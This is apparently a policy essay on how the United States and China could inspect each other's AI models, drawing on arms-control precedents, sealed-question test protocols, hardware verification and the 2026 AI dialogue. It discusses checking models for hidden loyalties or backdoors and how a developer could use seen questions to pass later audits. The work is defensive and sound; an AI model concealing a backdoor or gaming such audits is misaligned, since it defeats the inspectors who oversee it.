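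### How rivals have inspected each other before

Washington and Moscow allowed closer inspection than this while they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other. Under their 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, while Soviet inspectors lived next to one in Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Inspectors could measure the containers that left the factories but could look inside only a few. They needed to learn only whether any of the missiles were of the banned type, not how they worked.

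Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements follow this tradition and are similarly narrow. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods for detecting training runs and data centres that an agreement forbids, from satellite images and whistleblowers to inspections of data centres and developers. Inspectors can look for forbidden training runs and data centres by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but this would show nothing about whether a model has a hidden loyalty. The proposals are more useful here for how they would give inspectors access than for what the inspectors would look for.

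A jointly staffed centre would need different decision rules from Britain's Huawei centre, where the oversight board worked by consensus and GCHQ had the final say. If two governments ran a centre as equals, requiring consensus would let either one block an embarrassing finding. The joint centre would do better to certify only facts, such as which weights it tested, which programs it ran and what the model output, and leave each government to draw its own conclusions. The staff could still refuse to sign a false record, and a refusal would be informative.

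The centre would also need rules for handling the flaws it finds. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days. If that rule covers a model's software, a flaw that American inspectors report to a Chinese developer could reach the Chinese state before anyone fixes it. The United States has a process for deciding when its agencies may keep a flaw secret and use it. Both sides could agree to fix customers' systems before sharing details, as Britain sometimes did with Huawei.

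A third country could provide the building, visas for both teams and guards that neither side employs. The teams could not rely on it for much more, because the host might be spying for itself or secretly helping one side. For example, Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence. Each team should therefore inspect the equipment, put its own lock on the machine room, and be present whenever anyone opens it. Moving weights abroad also creates legal problems. China's proposed export rules might require a licence. If the United States restricted a model in the same way, even showing it to a Chinese inspector on American soil could count as an export under American law.

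### Two fears about copying

A developer's main fear is that the inspectors will leave with the model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. The developer would therefore have to ban personal electronics, search everyone who leaves and disable every unused socket on the machines. If the inspectors could take out only 100 pages of text a day, about 300,000 characters, smuggling the weights out in their notes would take roughly 9,000 years.

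The inspectors could also use the model's answers to train a model of their own, which is called distillation. Bot Mutiny reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way. An audit of 50,000 conversations with 500 tokens each would produce 25 million tokens, at most 2.5% of that amount. The audit would add little to what a determined copier can get from ordinary accounts, especially if the transcripts stay at the centre.

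What inspectors remember is harder to control. An inspector who studies the weights for a month will learn how the developer designed the model, and a good engineer could use that knowledge in their own country. Running the audit in a protected hardware enclave that releases only limited results would reduce this risk, if both governments trusted the chips.

The inspectors don't want the developer to see their questions, because the questions could help it pass the next audit and might reveal secret projects. But the developer can't give an unknown program access to its weights.

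The two sides can separate the test program from its questions. The developer reads the program in advance and checks that it can only send questions to the model and record scores. The inspectors publish a hash of their sealed questions before the developer hands over the model, so they can't change the questions later to make the model fail. If the model does fail, they show the developer only the questions behind the failure and never use those again. The inspectors would need many spare questions, but a model can help write them.

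The rival also needs a way to check the computer that runs the test. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, where the inspectors want a true measurement and the owner wants to hide the design. British and Norwegian scientists together built a simple detector that shows only a green or red light. One way to check such a device is to make ten copies and let the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the owner has altered one copy, the inspectors have a 90% chance of taking it home. If it has altered two or more, they will certainly take at least one. The owner's chance of cheating successfully is therefore at most 10%, provided the inspectors can recognise the alteration.

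This works for a network recorder or a device that stores scores, but not for a modern AI chip. The owner would also keep the copy that the inspectors used, since it might have stored secrets.

### What each side could trade

The two countries have different things to offer in a reciprocal access deal. The United States can already download many Chinese models, so it would gain very little from a deal that only opened weights on both sides. Chinese developers could offer what they have not published, such as training data, saved copies of the model from before political training, and the software on their hosted services. In return, an American developer could let Chinese inspectors run tests on its closed weights.

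Neither side has much reason to make this trade at present. Anthropic doesn't officially serve mainland China, and American civilian agencies can't buy from DeepSeek even if its model passes a test. Each side would have more reason to open its models to inspection if it got permission to sell in return. A country that wants to use models from both rivals may be a more promising place to start. It could require the same inspection of each model, in its own laboratory, and invite both governments to watch. An American developer would then open its model to keep a customer, and the United States wouldn't have to admit Chinese inspectors.

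### What the talks of 2026 produced

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The announced terms do not include model access or inspections.

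The incident channel could still be useful if either side suspects a backdoor. When China's vulnerability database accused Claude Code of sending data home, the two countries argued about it in public. With a working channel, Chinese engineers could send the suspicious code and network records to their American counterparts, who could get an answer from Anthropic within days. Both sides would also get some practice judging each other's technical evidence. But a government that finds a real backdoor may prefer to stay quiet and watch who uses it.

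By 19 November, Trump and Xi were publicly at odds again. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Inspecting one model for one customer would require a developer willing to open its model, a government willing to let it, and a buyer that might agree, but it would not require global regulation or even a treaty.
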